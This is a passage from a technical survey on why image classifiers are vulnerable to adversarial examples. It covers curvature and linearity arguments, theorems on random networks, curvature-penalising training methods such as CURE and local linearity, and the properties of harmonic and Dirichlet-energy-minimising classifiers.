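The steep straight line and the curve that is level at the input are equally vulnerable. A penalty on the gradient at the input would penalize the first but not the second. The bound from the local Lipschitz constant accounts for both, but for 1 − 100t² it certifies a radius of only 0.07, because it uses the steepest slope inside the ball for the attacker's whole path.

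In the last row, the score at first falls as fast as the straight line, then levels off at 0.17 and rises again. Curvature brings the boundary closer only if it bends the score down along the attacker's path. K does not depend on the sign of the curvature, so low curvature is one way to obtain a guarantee, but high curvature does not imply vulnerability.

### The claim that networks are too linear

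Goodfellow and colleagues extended their argument from linear classifiers to deep networks because designers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, and designers of sigmoid networks try to keep the units near the middle of their S-shaped curve, where it is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues supported this argument with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that treats the network as linear. One step of the attack, moving each MNIST pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, produced an error rate of 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

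A long step can succeed even if the network is not linear along the way. Comparing a one-step attack with a many-step one is a better test of linearity, since extra steps gain little on a nearly linear function. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, made this comparison on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. One step left 38.0% accuracy and twenty steps left 0.2%, so the gradient at the image poorly predicts the network's behavior near that limit. But perturbations within the limit can reach an ℓ2 distance of 0.87, and the decision boundary can be much closer. It was about 0.07 away for the ordinary network that Brau and colleagues plotted, so a network could be nearly linear as far as the boundary and strongly curved beyond it.

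Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the linear argument. They argued that w·x grows in proportion to the number of pixels n, just as its worst-case change does, so the ratio between the two stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine on each size. Both machines had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

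Each argument depends on a different assumption about how the weights relate to the images. If bright pixels tend to have positive weights for one class and negative weights for the other, the contributions to w·x add up and the score grows with n. This happened on MNIST, where the weight vector looked like the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, most contributions cancel and the score grows only as √n, so the perturbation needed per pixel shrinks as 1/√n.

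Tanay and Griffin also constructed a 10,000-dimensional linear classification problem that has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine separates the classes perfectly and gives the left half almost no weight. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 35. So linearity is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable, even in many dimensions.

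Their own explanation is that the boundary tilts towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the two classes lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The score x₁ puts the boundary at a distance of 1 from both points. The score x₁ + 10x₂ gives the same values at both points, but its boundary is only about 0.1 away. Both classifiers have the same training accuracy because x₂ does not vary in the data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* conjectures that adversarial training removes this tilt. Both classifiers are linear, so in terms of the bound, the tilted one is more fragile because its score is about ten times as steep for the same margin.

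### Why a gradient step fools a random network

In a network with random weights, the signs of the weights are unrelated to the input, which is the case that favours Goodfellow and colleagues. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, presented their theorems as a confirmation of the linearity hypothesis. They studied

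f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ψ(wᵢ·x),

where k is the number of hidden units and ψ is the activation function. Each output weight aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and each vector wᵢ has d independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. The input has length √d, and the sign of f is the decision.

The argument compares the sizes of f, its gradient and its Hessian. Each wᵢ·x is a standard normal variable, so each of the k terms in the sum has size about 1. Their signs are random, so they add up to about √k, and the factor 1/√k brings f(x) to about 1. The gradient, (1/√k) Σ aᵢψ′(wᵢ·x)wᵢ, is a sum of k vectors with random signs, and its length is about 1 for the same reason.

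The second derivative of f along a fixed direction u is a sum whose terms contain the factors (wᵢ·u)². These factors are only about 1/d, so the sum is also about 1/d. An attacker can instead search for the most curved direction, and because there are so many to choose from, this raises the curvature by a factor of about √d. K is therefore about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Substituting these sizes into the bound gives a slope term of about 1 and a curvature term of about 1/(2√d) at the boundary, which is at a distance of about 1. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the curvature term is about 0.009. The gradient therefore hardly changes before the boundary, and one step along it changes the sign of f. This step is short compared with the input, which has length √d, or about 55.

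For smooth activations, the proof covers any width that grows more slowly than exponentially in d. The ReLU has no second derivative at its corner, so Bubeck and colleagues bounded the change in the gradient directly, for widths between roughly d log² d and exp(d^0.24). In their experiments, a gradient step changed the sign of the output for all samples once d and k exceeded 50, but the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which for d = 50 can be longer than the input. The average step needed is more telling, because it stayed roughly constant as d and k grew, and also in networks with up to six hidden layers.

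*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers. The relative size of the perturbation is again of order 1/√d, with a constant that grows exponentially with depth. Leaving constants aside, the proof requires each of the ℓ hidden layers to have width at least (ℓ log w)^(240ℓ), where w is the largest width. No real network satisfies this condition, so the experiments are better support for the result in networks of realistic size.

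Bartlett and colleagues also showed that a random ReLU network gives almost the same output for every input of a given length if every layer is wide enough and there are at least d³ layers (29 billion for a CIFAR-10 image). Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it also can't distinguish between classes.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width for a broad class of activations, including non-smooth ones. The analysis is difficult because the direction of the step depends on the same random weights as the function. But at x, the inputs to the hidden units depend on the weights wᵢ only through the products wᵢ·x. Once these products are fixed, the parts of the wᵢ perpendicular to x are still random, and one can use their distribution to calculate f at the end of the step. This requires f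 to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not throughout a ball.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie on different linear pieces of a ReLU network, and that a line in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack crosses more pieces than a random line does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. But a network can be almost linear along a line that crosses many pieces, if the gradient changes little overall. In a random ReLU network with 3,072 inputs and 100,000 hidden units, a step of length 1 switches about 570 units on or off, yet the gradient changes by only about a tenth of its length. The gap between one-step and many-step attacks is better evidence of nonlinearity, because it depends on the combined effect of the changes in gradient.

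None of these theorems covers an ordinary trained image classifier. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Montanari and Wu cite a 2022 proof that trained two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples when the training set has at most about √d examples, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images.

### Lowering curvature during training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary networks on adversarial examples and measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the input before and after. They compared gradients a short but finite distance apart, because the scores of a ReLU network have zero second derivatives at almost every point, which would make an exact Hessian misleading.

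On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a few directions accounted for most of the curvature, and fine-tuning reduced it sharply. Fine-tuning also nearly closed the gap between one-step and twenty-step attacks. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network kept 61.0% accuracy under the one-step attack and 56.9% under the twenty-step attack. A robust network is easier to attack in the sense that a method that needs little computation already does most of the possible damage.

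To explain why curvature should matter, they approximated the loss by a quadratic function and bounded how far an input must move for the loss to reach the error threshold. Their lower bound has the same form as the two-term bound, with the slope and curvature of the loss in place of those of the score. The upper bound comes from moving along the most curved direction. Suppose the gradient has length 1, its component along the most curved direction is 0.5, and the loss must rise by 1. The distance is then between 1 and 2 without curvature, and between 0.36 and 0.40 with a curvature of 10. The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and that direction was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

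Adversarial training might lower curvature only as a side effect, so a method called CURE penalises curvature directly. It adds to the loss the squared change in the gradient between the image and a point a short step away in the direction of the gradient's signs. CURE does not train the network to classify the shifted point correctly, so it does not train on adversarial examples in the usual sense. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training and 43.7% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. On SVHN at 12/255, robust accuracy rose from 0.9% to 28.4%.

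Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured nonlinearity over the entire permitted ball. For a loss ℓ, they defined

γ = max over permitted δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|,

the largest error of the linear approximation. The loss can then change by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ. This is the two-term bound again, with γ in place of ε²K/2, and it needs no second derivatives. Their training method searches for the δ with the largest error and penalises both terms there.

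They compared it with other methods on one CIFAR-10 architecture, using perturbations of up to 8/255 and a smooth version of the ReLU throughout. The table gives accuracies in percent. The strongest attack targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean | Twenty-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| CURE | 84.3 | 48.6 | 45.4 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 51.6 | 49.5 |
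| Local linearity | 86.8 | 54.2 | 51.1 |

On ImageNet at 4/255, the local linearity method reached 47.0% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, against 39.7% for adversarial training, and took 7 hours to train instead of 36. At 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and the locally linear network's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

These were leading results in 2019, and they show that penalising nonlinearity can make a network withstand strong attacks. But the result seems to depend on the details of training, since the locally linear CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues tested a year later was much less robust.

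### The slope inside the curvature of the loss

Both methods penalise the curvature of the loss, which is not the curvature of the scores. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ℓ = log(1 + e^(−g)). Let q = 1/(1 + e^g) be the probability of the wrong class. Differentiating twice along a line gives

ℓ″ = q(1 − q)(g′)² − q g″.

The first term contains the squared slope of the score. If g = 1 − 10t, the score is linear, but the loss has a second derivative of 19.7 at the input. Reducing the slope to 1 at the same margin lowers the second derivative to 0.2 and moves the boundary ten times as far away. A penalty on the curvature of the loss therefore also makes the scores less steep, so CURE's success does not show that the curvature of the scores mattered.

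The curvature of the loss also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing g by ten lowers the second derivative of the loss from 19.7 to 0.25 without moving the boundary. Smaller scores could therefore explain part of the fall in curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured, but none of the gain in accuracy under attack.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) splits the Hessian into the same two parts and argues that the part from the curvature of the scores is negligible in input space. In the two-class formula, this requires the score's curvature to be small compared with its squared slope. Confidence alone isn't enough, because both terms shrink with q. The requirement is plausible for a steep ReLU network between its corners, but less obvious over a distance that crosses many of them.

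Qin and colleagues proved a related result for γ. If p is the probability of the correct class, then for cross-entropy

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p),

where e is the error of a quadratic approximation that uses only the slopes of the scores. With p = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and e = 0, the slope term is at most 0.47, so the loss can rise by at most 0.57, from 0.11 to 0.68. With two classes an error requires a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, so the decision is just safe. A nearly linear loss therefore has to be fairly flat as well, provided that the network is confident and e is small. The experiments agree: penalising γ alone gave 49.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack, and adding the slope term raised it to 51.1%. On ImageNet the slope term mattered more, raising robust accuracy from 41.3% to 47.0%.

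This removes most of the apparent conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues. A nearly linear score is robust if its slope is small relative to its margin. If the slope is large, the score is fragile, and its straightness makes the adversarial example easy to find. The random networks are fragile in this way, with a slope of about 1 and a value of about 1 at an input of length 55. CURE and local linearity training push networks towards the robust case, because they lower both terms of the bound. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that linear behaviour can be enough for an attack to work, but their proposed remedy of more nonlinear models does not follow, because extra curvature helps only if it flattens the score before it reaches zero.

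### Low curvature and gradients that mislead

Gradient-based attacks can fail when the loss a short distance away differs greatly from what the gradient predicts. γ measures this difference, so attacks cannot fail for this reason on a network whose γ is small throughout the ball. Adversarial training with too weak an attack can produce a large γ. When Qin and colleagues used only one or two attack steps during training, γ was around 10, and the strongest attack reduced accuracy to 0%. With four or more steps, γ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy under attack was about 46%. Training with one or two steps had curved the loss so that short attacks failed. A network trained instead with a two-step search that penalised γ kept 44.5% accuracy under attack.

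*SORA* (2026) studies the same failure under the name catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks. Earlier work had found that the loss surface becomes highly distorted when this happens, but there was still no precise account of the distortion in 2026.

Low curvature at the image itself gives no such protection. Goodfellow's staircase, which rounds each pixel before passing the image to a fragile network, has zero slope and zero curvature at almost every input. The measurement has to cover the distances an attacker can use. Even then, the measured γ is only a lower bound on the true value, because the gradient search used to find it can miss the worst point.

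Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore tested CURE in other ways. On a larger network, raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that uses no gradients left accuracy at 44.5%, so it found fewer errors than the gradient attack. Both results are evidence that misleading gradients don't explain CURE's accuracy under attack, although neither proves it.

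A proven limit on K avoids the problem because it involves no search. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such a limit layer by layer and uses it to certify radii and as a training penalty. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the limits on how fast each layer's slope can change add up, so ten layers with a limit of 0.05 each give K = 0.5. Suppose such a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and at some input its score difference is 0.4 and its slope is 0.2. The Lipschitz bound certifies a radius of 0.4, and the two-term bound certifies 0.93. The method needs smooth activations because a ReLU has no finite K.

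### Evidence since 2025

Recent studies mostly confirm that robust training is associated with low curvature, but they measure curvature in different ways. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) examines how sharply a sequence of inputs bends in a network's internal representations. In a ResNet50, adversarial training reduced this bending to below that of the input sequence. Training for robustness to small shifts of the image reduced it only slightly, and higher test accuracy did not predict less bending. It is therefore unlikely that all kinds of robust training substantially straighten representations, and at least one adversarially trained network did not show the reduction in bending. A straight path through representations is also a different property from a small Hessian of the score.

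*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) measures how fast a network's higher derivatives with respect to its input grow with each differentiation. Differentiating sin(kx) multiplies its amplitude by k each time, so rapid growth indicates fine ripples. Penalising this growth on MNIST and a two-dimensional problem gave flatter functions and better-calibrated probabilities, with accuracy similar to that of an existing method. These results do not establish how far the decision boundary moved.

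Other work changes the activation function, which is a source of the network's curvature. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activations with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, where robustness on new images declines as adversarial training continues. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also studies activation curvature, but measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights, not its input. It also warns that the trace of a Hessian can be misleading because positive and negative curvatures cancel. The same problem arises for curvature with respect to the input. For example, 1 + 100(x² − y²) has second derivatives of 200 and −200, which sum to zero, yet the boundary is only 0.1 from the origin.

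Whether the curvature of the scores has an effect of its own is still an open question. A test would have to vary K while keeping the ratio of the slope at the input to the margin fixed. CURE, local linearity training and adversarial training all change both. According to the two-term bound, curvature matters little if Km is much smaller than s², as in random networks, and dominates if Km is much larger. Nobody seems to have measured Km/s² for the scores, instead of the loss, across the distance from the input to the boundary in trained networks of practical size.

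## What harmonicity implies for a classifier

A function is harmonic on a region if the trace of its Hessian is zero everywhere in that region. A harmonic function can still have large curvatures, because they can cancel in the trace, as they do in 1 + 100(x² − y²). In *Harmonic Machine Learning Models are Robust*, Kersting, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed that classifiers are more robust when they are closer to harmonic. They measured closeness by how far a classifier's value at each point is from its average around that point. Theorems about exactly harmonic functions give this idea some support, but much less in many dimensions than in two.

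### The mean-value property and enclosed pockets

The trace of the Hessian is also called the Laplacian:

Δf = ∂²f/∂x₁² + … + ∂²f/∂xₙ².

In one dimension, the only functions that satisfy Δf = 0 are straight lines. In two dimensions, upward bending along one axis must offset downward bending along the other, as in the saddle x² − y².

Equivalently, a function is harmonic if it has the mean-value property, meaning that its value at each point equals its average over any ball around that point that fits inside the region. A Taylor expansion shows how this property relates to the Laplacian. Over a ball of radius r, the linear terms average to zero by symmetry, and each squared coordinate averages r²/(n + 2). The average therefore exceeds f(x) by about r²Δf/(2(n + 2)), which is zero when the Laplacian is zero. For harmonic functions, the average equals f(x) exactly at every radius.

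This gives the maximum principle, that a harmonic function on a connected region can take its highest and lowest values only on the region's edge, unless it is constant. Suppose the function takes its lowest value at an interior point. The average over a small ball around that point equals the minimum, and no value in the ball is lower, so every value in the ball equals it. Repeating the argument with overlapping balls shows that the function is constant. The same argument applies to the highest value.

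In a harmonic classifier with two classes, A and B, neither class can enclose a pocket of the other. Let g be the score of A minus the score of B. If A surrounded a pocket of B, g would be zero on the pocket's edge and negative inside, so it would have a minimum in the interior, which a harmonic function cannot have. This is the strongest argument for harmonicity, because Szegedy and colleagues suspected in 2013 that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. But it also means that a harmonic classifier cannot be correct when one class really does surround the other. Kersting and colleagues concede that a function without local maxima or minima is too restrictive for real models, and ask only that a model be close to harmonic in most places.

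With more than two classes, the theorem still rules out a pocket surrounded by a single class, but several classes together can enclose one. For example, three classes could have scores x, −x/2 + (√3/2)y and −x/2 − (√3/2)y, and a fourth a constant score of 0.1. All four scores are linear and therefore harmonic. The fourth class has the highest score in a triangle around the origin, and every input in that triangle is within 0.1 of the decision boundary.

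Even with two classes, a region that has to reach the edge of the domain can still be thin, and it can pass arbitrarily close to any input.

### How steep a bounded harmonic function can be

Suppose |f| is at most M on a ball of radius R. The slope of f in a fixed direction u is harmonic, so its value at the centre equals its average over the ball. By the divergence theorem, this average equals the integral of f ν·u over the ball's surface, divided by the ball's volume, where ν is the outward unit normal. Since |f| ≤ M, |ν·u| ≤ 1, and the surface area is n/R times the volume, the slope at the centre is at most nM/R.

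This bound takes ν·u to be 1 everywhere on the surface. On a high-dimensional sphere it is typically only about 1/√n, and using its average size instead gives the best possible constant. *A proof of the Khavinson conjecture* (Melentijević, 2019) gives the formula for a ball of any radius. The slope is at most CM/R, where C is twice the volume of the unit ball in n − 1 dimensions divided by the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions. C is 4/π ≈ 1.27 for n = 2 and about √(2n/π) for large n. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, this lowers the limit from 3,072M/R to about 44M/R.

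Liu (2020), in *Schwarz-Pick lemma for harmonic functions*, extended the bound to points away from the centre. At a distance s from the centre, the limit grows by a factor of 1/(1 − s²/R²). This holds in two dimensions and in four or more, while three dimensions need a slightly larger constant. Integrating the limit along a straight path from the centre yields a robustness guarantee: if the margin is m,

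adversarial distance ≥ R tanh(m/(CM)).

With m = M/2, this guaranteed radius is 0.37R in two dimensions but 0.011R for a CIFAR-10 image. Guaranteeing an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 would require the score difference to be harmonic and bounded by M on a ball of radius 1.3 in two dimensions and 44 for the image. If pixel intensities run from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images can be at most 55 apart, so the larger ball would extend far beyond the set of valid images.

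The harmonic function that reaches the limit at the centre equals M on one half of the ball's surface and −M on the other. Near the centre of a high-dimensional ball, its value at a height s above the dividing plane is close to M(2Φ(s√n/R) − 1), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. This value rises from 0 to 0.95M over a distance of 2R/√n, which is 3.6% of the radius when n = 3,072.

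Letting R grow gives Liouville's theorem. If f is harmonic on all of space and |f| never exceeds M, its slope at every point is at most nM/R for every R, so the slope is zero and f is constant. A softmax probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can be harmonic everywhere only if the network gives every input the same probability.

Logits have no such limits, so whether a classifier is harmonic depends on which output one examines. The logit 10t is harmonic, while the probability 1/(1 + e^(−10t)) is not, although both give the same decisions. By the Cauchy–Kovalevskaya theorem, any decision boundary that is locally the graph of a convergent power series is also the zero set of a harmonic function within a thin enough layer around it. Requiring a score to be harmonic near the boundary therefore puts almost no restriction on where the boundary lies.

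### Fragile classifiers that are harmonic

Adding a linear term to a function changes its slope but not its Laplacian. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂, which illustrated Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, are therefore both harmonic, although the second is about ten times as fragile.

A harmonic function can also have arbitrarily large curvature. The score difference 1 + K(x² − y²) is harmonic for every K, and its boundary lies 1/√K from the origin. With K = 100, that distance is 0.1, the same as for 1 − 100t², which is far from harmonic.

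A harmonic function can even be fragile at every input. One example is e^(kx) sin(ky). Differentiating it twice with respect to x multiplies it by k², and differentiating it twice with respect to y multiplies it by −k², so its Laplacian is zero. The function changes sign on parallel lines π/k apart. With k = 100, every point in the plane is within 0.016 of the decision boundary, yet there are no enclosed pockets, because the strips between the lines extend to infinity in both directions.

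In two dimensions this function has to grow very fast in order to oscillate. Between x = 0 and x = 1 it increases by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, about 10⁴³, so one might expect a limit on the size of the scores to exclude it. In many dimensions, however, the growth can be spread over all the other coordinates:

f = sin(ky) · cosh(kx₁/√(n − 1)) · … · cosh(kxₙ₋₁/√(n − 1)).

Each of the n − 1 cosh factors contributes k²/(n − 1) times f to the Laplacian, and together these terms cancel the −k² f from the sine. The boundaries are still π/k apart, which is 0.031 for k = 100. With n = 3,072, however, the amplitude of the oscillation grows at most about fivefold within a distance of 1 from the origin. A limit on the scores that would exclude the function in the plane therefore does not exclude this one.

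A zero Laplacian at nearly every input is little evidence that a classifier is robust, because robust and fragile ReLU networks both have this property. A ReLU network is linear on each of its pieces, so its Laplacian is zero except at the kinks between them. The mean-value property is stricter, because the average over a ball that crosses a kink can differ from the value at the ball's centre. For |t|, the average between −r and r is r/2, but the value at zero is 0. Any continuous function with the mean-value property is infinitely differentiable, so it cannot have kinks. A ReLU network that is exactly harmonic on a connected region is therefore a single linear function there.

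### Gaussian smoothing as heat flow

Randomised smoothing averages a classifier's votes over Gaussian noise. Averaging the scores instead makes the connection with harmonicity easy to see. Let u be the average of f when the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Each squared noise coordinate averages σ², so the same Taylor expansion as before gives

∂u/∂(σ²) = ½Δu.

This is the heat equation, with σ² as time. As σ² increases, peaks fall, valleys rise, and the value stays momentarily constant wherever the Laplacian is zero. If f is harmonic on all of space and grows slowly enough for the average to exist, smoothing never changes it, because Gaussian noise is a mixture of uniform distributions on spheres around x, and the average of f over each sphere is f(x).

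The score y + ½ sin(100y) and the harmonic score y + ½ e^(100x) sin(100y) are identical on the line x = 0, where both change sign about 30 times between y = −½ and y = ½. Smoothing with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.05 multiplies sin(100y) by e^(−12.5), about four millionths. The first score becomes almost exactly y, with a single boundary at y = 0. In the harmonic score, the noise in x also multiplies the average of e^(100x) by e^(12.5), which exactly offsets the damping, so none of its boundaries move.

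Smoothing the scores improves robustness only if they are not already harmonic. But votes lie between 0 and 1, so by Liouville's theorem they cannot be harmonic on all of space unless they are constant. The guarantee from randomised smoothing relies on a limit on the slope and does not require harmonicity.

Harmonicity on a ball limits a function's slope at the centre about as much as smoothing with Gaussian noise whose typical length equals the ball's radius. If the function's values lie between −M and M, smoothing with noise of standard deviation σ keeps its slope at or below √(2/π)M/σ. When the input dimension n is large, harmonicity on a ball of radius R gives the same limit at the centre if σ = R/√n, and noise of this size has a typical length of σ√n = R. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.25, the corresponding ball has a radius of about 14.

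### Average slope and greatest slope

Harmonic functions also minimise the Dirichlet energy,

E[f] = ∫ ‖∇f‖² dx,

among all functions with the same values on the edge of the region. To see why, add to a harmonic f any change h that is zero on the edge. The energy becomes E[f] + E[h] + 2∫∇f·∇h dx. Integrating by parts turns the last term into −2∫hΔf dx, which is zero, so the change can only raise the energy.

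A harmonic function thus minimises the average squared slope, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the greatest slope. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, treat both quantities as penalties in one family, which also includes the average slope. They point out that minimising only the greatest slope has more than one solution. Once the steepest part is fixed, the function can vary elsewhere without changing the maximum.

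The absolutely minimal Lipschitz extension removes this freedom by requiring the smallest possible Lipschitz constant on every subregion, given the values on that subregion's boundary. Such a function is called infinity-harmonic, and where it is smooth, its second derivative along its gradient is zero. The ordinary Laplacian adds up the second derivatives in all n directions, so curvature in directions that matter less to an attacker can cancel curvature along the gradient.

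*Asymptotic behavior of ℓp-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning* (El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a function that must be 0 at the origin and 1 on the unit sphere. The infinity-harmonic solution is the distance from the origin, ‖x‖, which is not harmonic in more than one dimension.

Giving the inner class some size shows the effect on robustness. Suppose one class fills a ball of radius 0.1 around the origin and the other begins at radius 1. Let f be 0 on the inner surface and 1 on the outer one, with the decision boundary at f = ½. The infinity-harmonic solution rises in a straight line and puts the boundary midway. At radius r, the harmonic solution for n > 2 is

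f = (0.1²⁻ⁿ − r²⁻ⁿ) / (0.1²⁻ⁿ − 1),

and for n = 2 a logarithm replaces the powers.

| Solution | Greatest slope | Distance from inner class to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity-harmonic, any n | 1.1 | 0.45 |
| Harmonic, n = 2 | 4.3 | 0.22 |
| Harmonic, n = 3 | 11 | 0.082 |
| Harmonic, n = 10 | 80 | 0.0091 |
| Harmonic, n = 3,072 | 30,700 | 0.000023 |

All of these classifiers are perfectly accurate on the two classes. In high dimensions, a thin layer around the inner ball has almost no volume compared with the rest of the region, so a very steep rise there adds little to the average. The harmonic solution puts the boundary nearly 0.9 from the outer class and almost touching the inner class.

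### Isolated labels and spikes

If the inner class shrinks to a single point, harmonic interpolation fails completely. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009) proved this in *Statistical Analysis of Semi-Supervised Learning* for a popular method of learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The method connects nearby examples in a graph, keeps the known labels fixed, and chooses the other values to minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between neighbours. Each unlabelled value then equals the weighted average of its neighbours' values, which is a discrete version of the mean-value property.

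As unlabelled examples accumulate and the connections become shorter, the sum approaches the Dirichlet energy weighted by p(x)², where p is the density of the data. In one dimension this gives a sensible solution, which is linear between labelled points if the density is uniform and otherwise changes faster where data are scarce.

For more than two dimensions, Nadler and colleagues considered a label of 0 at the origin, a label of 1 at a distance of 1, and the function min(‖x‖/ε, 1). This function fits both labels and equals 1 outside a ball of radius ε. Inside the ball, the squared slope is 1/ε² and the volume is proportional to εⁿ, so the energy is proportional to εⁿ⁻². As ε shrinks, the energy goes to zero and the function becomes constant except for a spike at the origin. In three dimensions, shrinking ε from 1 to 0.01 lowers the energy a hundredfold if the density is uniform. In two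 dimensions, the energy also goes to zero, but more slowly and with a logarithmic spike. Replacing the exact labels with a penalty for missing them doesn't prevent this, because the spikes fit the labels and so incur no penalty.

A similar argument uses random walks. With labels of +1 and −1, the value at a point depends on the probability that a random walk from there reaches a point labelled +1 before one labelled −1. With enough unlabelled data, the walk wanders through the whole dataset before it reaches any labelled point, so the probability hardly depends on where the walk started.

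Nadler and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 points from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, with two labeled points in each cluster. Nearly all the predicted values were close to zero, and classifying by their sign gave an error rate of 45%. A better threshold recovered sensible classes, so the values still contained useful information, but the method does not specify that threshold. Stopping an iterative solver before convergence gave an error rate of 17% on the same problem.

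El Alaoui and colleagues generalised the result by penalising the p-th power of the slope. The energy of a spike is then proportional to εⁿ⁻ᵖ, so it vanishes in the limit if p is less than n. If p = n, the energy of a logarithmic spike also vanishes. From p = n + 1 upwards the solution is continuous, and as p goes to infinity it approaches the absolutely minimal Lipschitz extension. For data that fill all 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, continuity would require p to be at least 3,073, which is close to penalising the greatest slope alone. *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Slepčev and Thorpe, 2017) later proved how quickly the graph's connections may shorten for such limits to hold.

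Penalising the greatest slope has the disadvantage that the solution no longer depends on where the data are dense. El Alaoui and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional target that is flat except for a steep rise of width 2ε in a gap with little data. Their error bound does not depend on ε for p = 2 but grows as ε^(−2/3) for p = ∞, and simulations were consistent with this. Density-weighted harmonic interpolation can place a steep transition in the gap between classes, where it does not reduce robustness.

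Training images are also isolated labelled points. A classifier flexible enough to fit them with minimal Dirichlet energy would be almost constant, with a spike at each image whose label differed from the constant. Those images would be correctly classified but have adversarial distances close to zero. Real networks have a limited number of weights, so they need not behave this way. The gradient regularisation that Yang and colleagues tested also differs from a Dirichlet penalty. It measures the slope at the training images, where a pointed spike is steep, while a Dirichlet penalty averages over the whole input space.

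### Holomorphic classifiers and the Dirichlet-energy rule

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2022), in *An Analytic Framework for Robust Training of Artificial Neural Networks*, nevertheless propose minimising Dirichlet energy to make classifiers robust. They call a learning rule robust if, for any tolerance ε, any two sufficiently large training sets lead to functions that differ by at most ε at every input. This definition requires stability under a change of training set, but it doesn't require a large adversarial distance. For example, a rule that ignored its data and always returned sin(100y) would satisfy it, even though changing y by π/100 flips the function's sign.

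Barati and colleagues connect the two ideas by arguing that any adversarial example would eventually appear in a larger training set, and that learning it would change the function by more than ε. The argument holds if the rule corrects every such error by more than ε. Even then, the conclusion applies only once the training set is large enough, and the theorem gives no estimate of that size.

Barati and colleagues use holomorphic classifiers, which are functions of complex variables that have a complex derivative. The real part of the output determines the class. The real and imaginary parts of a holomorphic function are always harmonic, but this alone does not make a classifier robust. For example, e^(kx) sin(ky) is the imaginary part of e^(kz), where z = x + iy, and it changes sign over very short distances in y when k is large. Barati and colleagues chose holomorphic functions largely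 because, when a sequence of them converges, the derivatives converge too. They use this property to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models.

They found fragile holomorphic classifiers in their own experiment. They used polynomials in z to separate the left and right halves of a disc, with 30 training points on its edge. With the usual penalty on the coefficients, the decision boundary crossed the edge more often than necessary. Replacing that penalty with the Dirichlet energy removed the extra crossings.

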